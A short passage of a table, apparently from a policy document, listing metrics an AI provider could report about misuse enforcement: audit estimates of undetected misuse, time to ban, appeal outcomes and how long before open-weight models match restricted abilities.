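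| Misuse among unflagged accounts | The range consistent with a random audit, and the share of traffic that the auditors could not read |
| Time from the first harmful request to the ban | The median and the slowest tenth |
| Bans that users appealed | The share overturned and the median time to a decision |
| Lead over open-weight models | Months until a downloadable model matched each restricted ability, and the test used |
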